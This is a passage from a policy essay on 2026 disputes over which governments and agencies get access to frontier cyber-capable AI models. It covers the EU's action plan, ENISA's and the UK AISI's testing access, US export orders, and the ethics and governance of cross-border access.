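The European Commission responded on 7 July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It complained that foreign companies decide who gets the strongest models, often without disclosing their criteria. By the end of 2026 it plans to publish a blueprint with criteria for giving European authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers access. The blueprint should also cover what the EU will do if a provider or a foreign government withdraws access.

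None of this requires a provider to give anyone access. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the plan would bring no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. The Commission also plans a secure platform for testing models on cybersecurity tasks, but participants will have to bring their own access keys and pay their own costs. The platform will therefore help organisations that already have access much more than those that don't.

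ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 in September and was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, but ENISA didn't get access to it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI didn't get access before the release either, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic release.

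| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted US organisations | Yes | Yes, except 12–26 June | Yes |
| UK's AISI | Yes | Yes | Not at release |
| EU's ENISA | No | From September | Not at release |

Kelly reported that by 25 September no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that the White House had reportedly asked AI companies to let American agencies test new models before the British. Some British officials suspected that the US administration had asked Anthropic to hold back the model, but nobody had confirmed this, according to the Financial Times as relayed by Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad as soon as possible.

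CNA reports that Anthropic's three-tier programme includes Mythos 5.1 at every level, which could give European organisations another way to get access to the model. But a European power company that wants the fewest restrictions needs approval from the US government as well as from Anthropic.

The wait used up much of the defenders' head start. Open-weight models had been catching up fast enough that a free equivalent of Mythos Preview could have appeared at any time from August, but ENISA's testers did not start until September.

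However, earlier access might not have made European networks much safer. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that run IT systems for other organisations took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems, and 43% had gone a full year without a security assessment, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). As with Glasswing's open-source findings, repair is the slow step, so a company that needs three months to install a patch gains little from a model that finds the flaw a few weeks sooner. ENISA's access is more useful for learning what attackers will soon be able to do, and therefore how urgently those companies need to speed up.

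### Should the benefits cross borders?

If the goal is total benefit and everyone's gains count equally, a flaw repaired in Lisbon is worth as much as one repaired in Boston. Some of the benefit of European repairs also reaches the United States, because American companies use European suppliers and the same software. A new user would probably add the most in countries that have no access, because a first team of testers in Poland can check Polish systems that nobody else has examined, while a seventh team in the United States may find little that the first six missed.

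Rawls's difference principle gives less guidance here, since he meant it mainly for the institutions of one society. A prioritarian, who puts the worse off first, would count people abroad but would not give the EU priority, because Europe is rich. A hospital in Malawi would have a better claim than ENISA. Most of the public argument in 2026 was about access for allied governments, which is a narrower question than sharing AI's benefits with the world.

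Restriction can also push customers elsewhere. Andrew Bloster of Black Duck, a software security company, told ITPro that security managers around the world had become wary of depending on models that a government can suddenly remove from the market. Keven Knight of the security company Talion said that China's 360 Security Technology had just launched a similar platform, so limiting American models would leave Western organisations behind. Both work for companies that sell security services, but the problem they describe is real. The Commission now wants large investments in Europe's own frontier models, partly because it can't rely on foreign ones. Europe may pay more to build these abilities than it would have paid to buy them, although a second supplier would give everyone some protection if the first became unavailable.

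On the other side, each additional holder is another place where somebody can steal or misuse a model. The American authorities can inspect an American company and prosecute its staff, but they have less power over a company in another country, so the same vetting may give them less assurance. A government also has special duties to its own citizens, who would reasonably blame it if a model built under its supervision helped foreign attackers. And a country that shares its best tools immediately may lose some of the advantage that made them worth investing in. Lutnick said one aim of the work on Fable 5 was to strengthen "America's leadership in AI".

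Mike Britton, an executive at Abnormal AI, defended the June arrangement for Mythos, calling a controlled release to vetted US organisations the right model. But much of his argument is about vetting and would apply equally to a vetted organisation in Denmark.

The security arguments are good reasons to check foreign users carefully and to refuse some of them. They are weak reasons to refuse an allied government's cybersecurity agency, which has a strong interest in preventing attacks and can sign an agreement with the US government about how it will protect the model. The argument from duties to citizens doesn't support refusal either if the agency's work makes shared software safer for Americans. The remaining reason is the wish to stay ahead of other countries, which may be a legitimate national aim but isn't a safety reason. A government that refuses access for that reason should say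 so.

### Who may decide

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, including those abroad. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told POLITICO that it was deeply concerning for companies, rather than regulators, to decide how to handle such risks. When the US government later stepped in with its June 2026 export order, Anthropic objected that the process wasn't transparent, fair or clear. The European Commission had much the same complaint about the companies' own access programmes. Anthropic has since published admission criteria, which partly addresses that complaint.

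Since 2 August the Commission has been able to request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also ask a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. But it has no similar power to make a company supply a model, and a company that keeps its strongest version off the European market may avoid most of these obligations. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe, so the Commission has a much better claim to examine it than to examine Mythos 5, the version that worried European agencies most.

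The US government has the most control over access because it can stop an American company from serving anyone abroad. Foreign hospitals and agencies bear some of the consequences, but they cannot vote in American elections and have no obvious way to appeal. An agreement between allies could give them a way to appeal. For example, it could let an agency that passes a common security check keep its access during an emergency order unless the US government gives a specific reason to remove it.

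Emergency orders could also expire after two weeks unless officials publish a summary of their evidence. The government could still act within hours when it fears an attack, but it would have to explain itself before extending the order. The government should also address the problem that turned a ban on foreigners into a ban on everybody. Companies could check every customer's nationality in advance, but this would intrude on hundreds of millions of people and do little to stop an attacker with a false passport. If the order had covered only the risky ability, Anthropic could have switched that off for all users with a filter, and the rest of Fable 5 would have kept working in every country.
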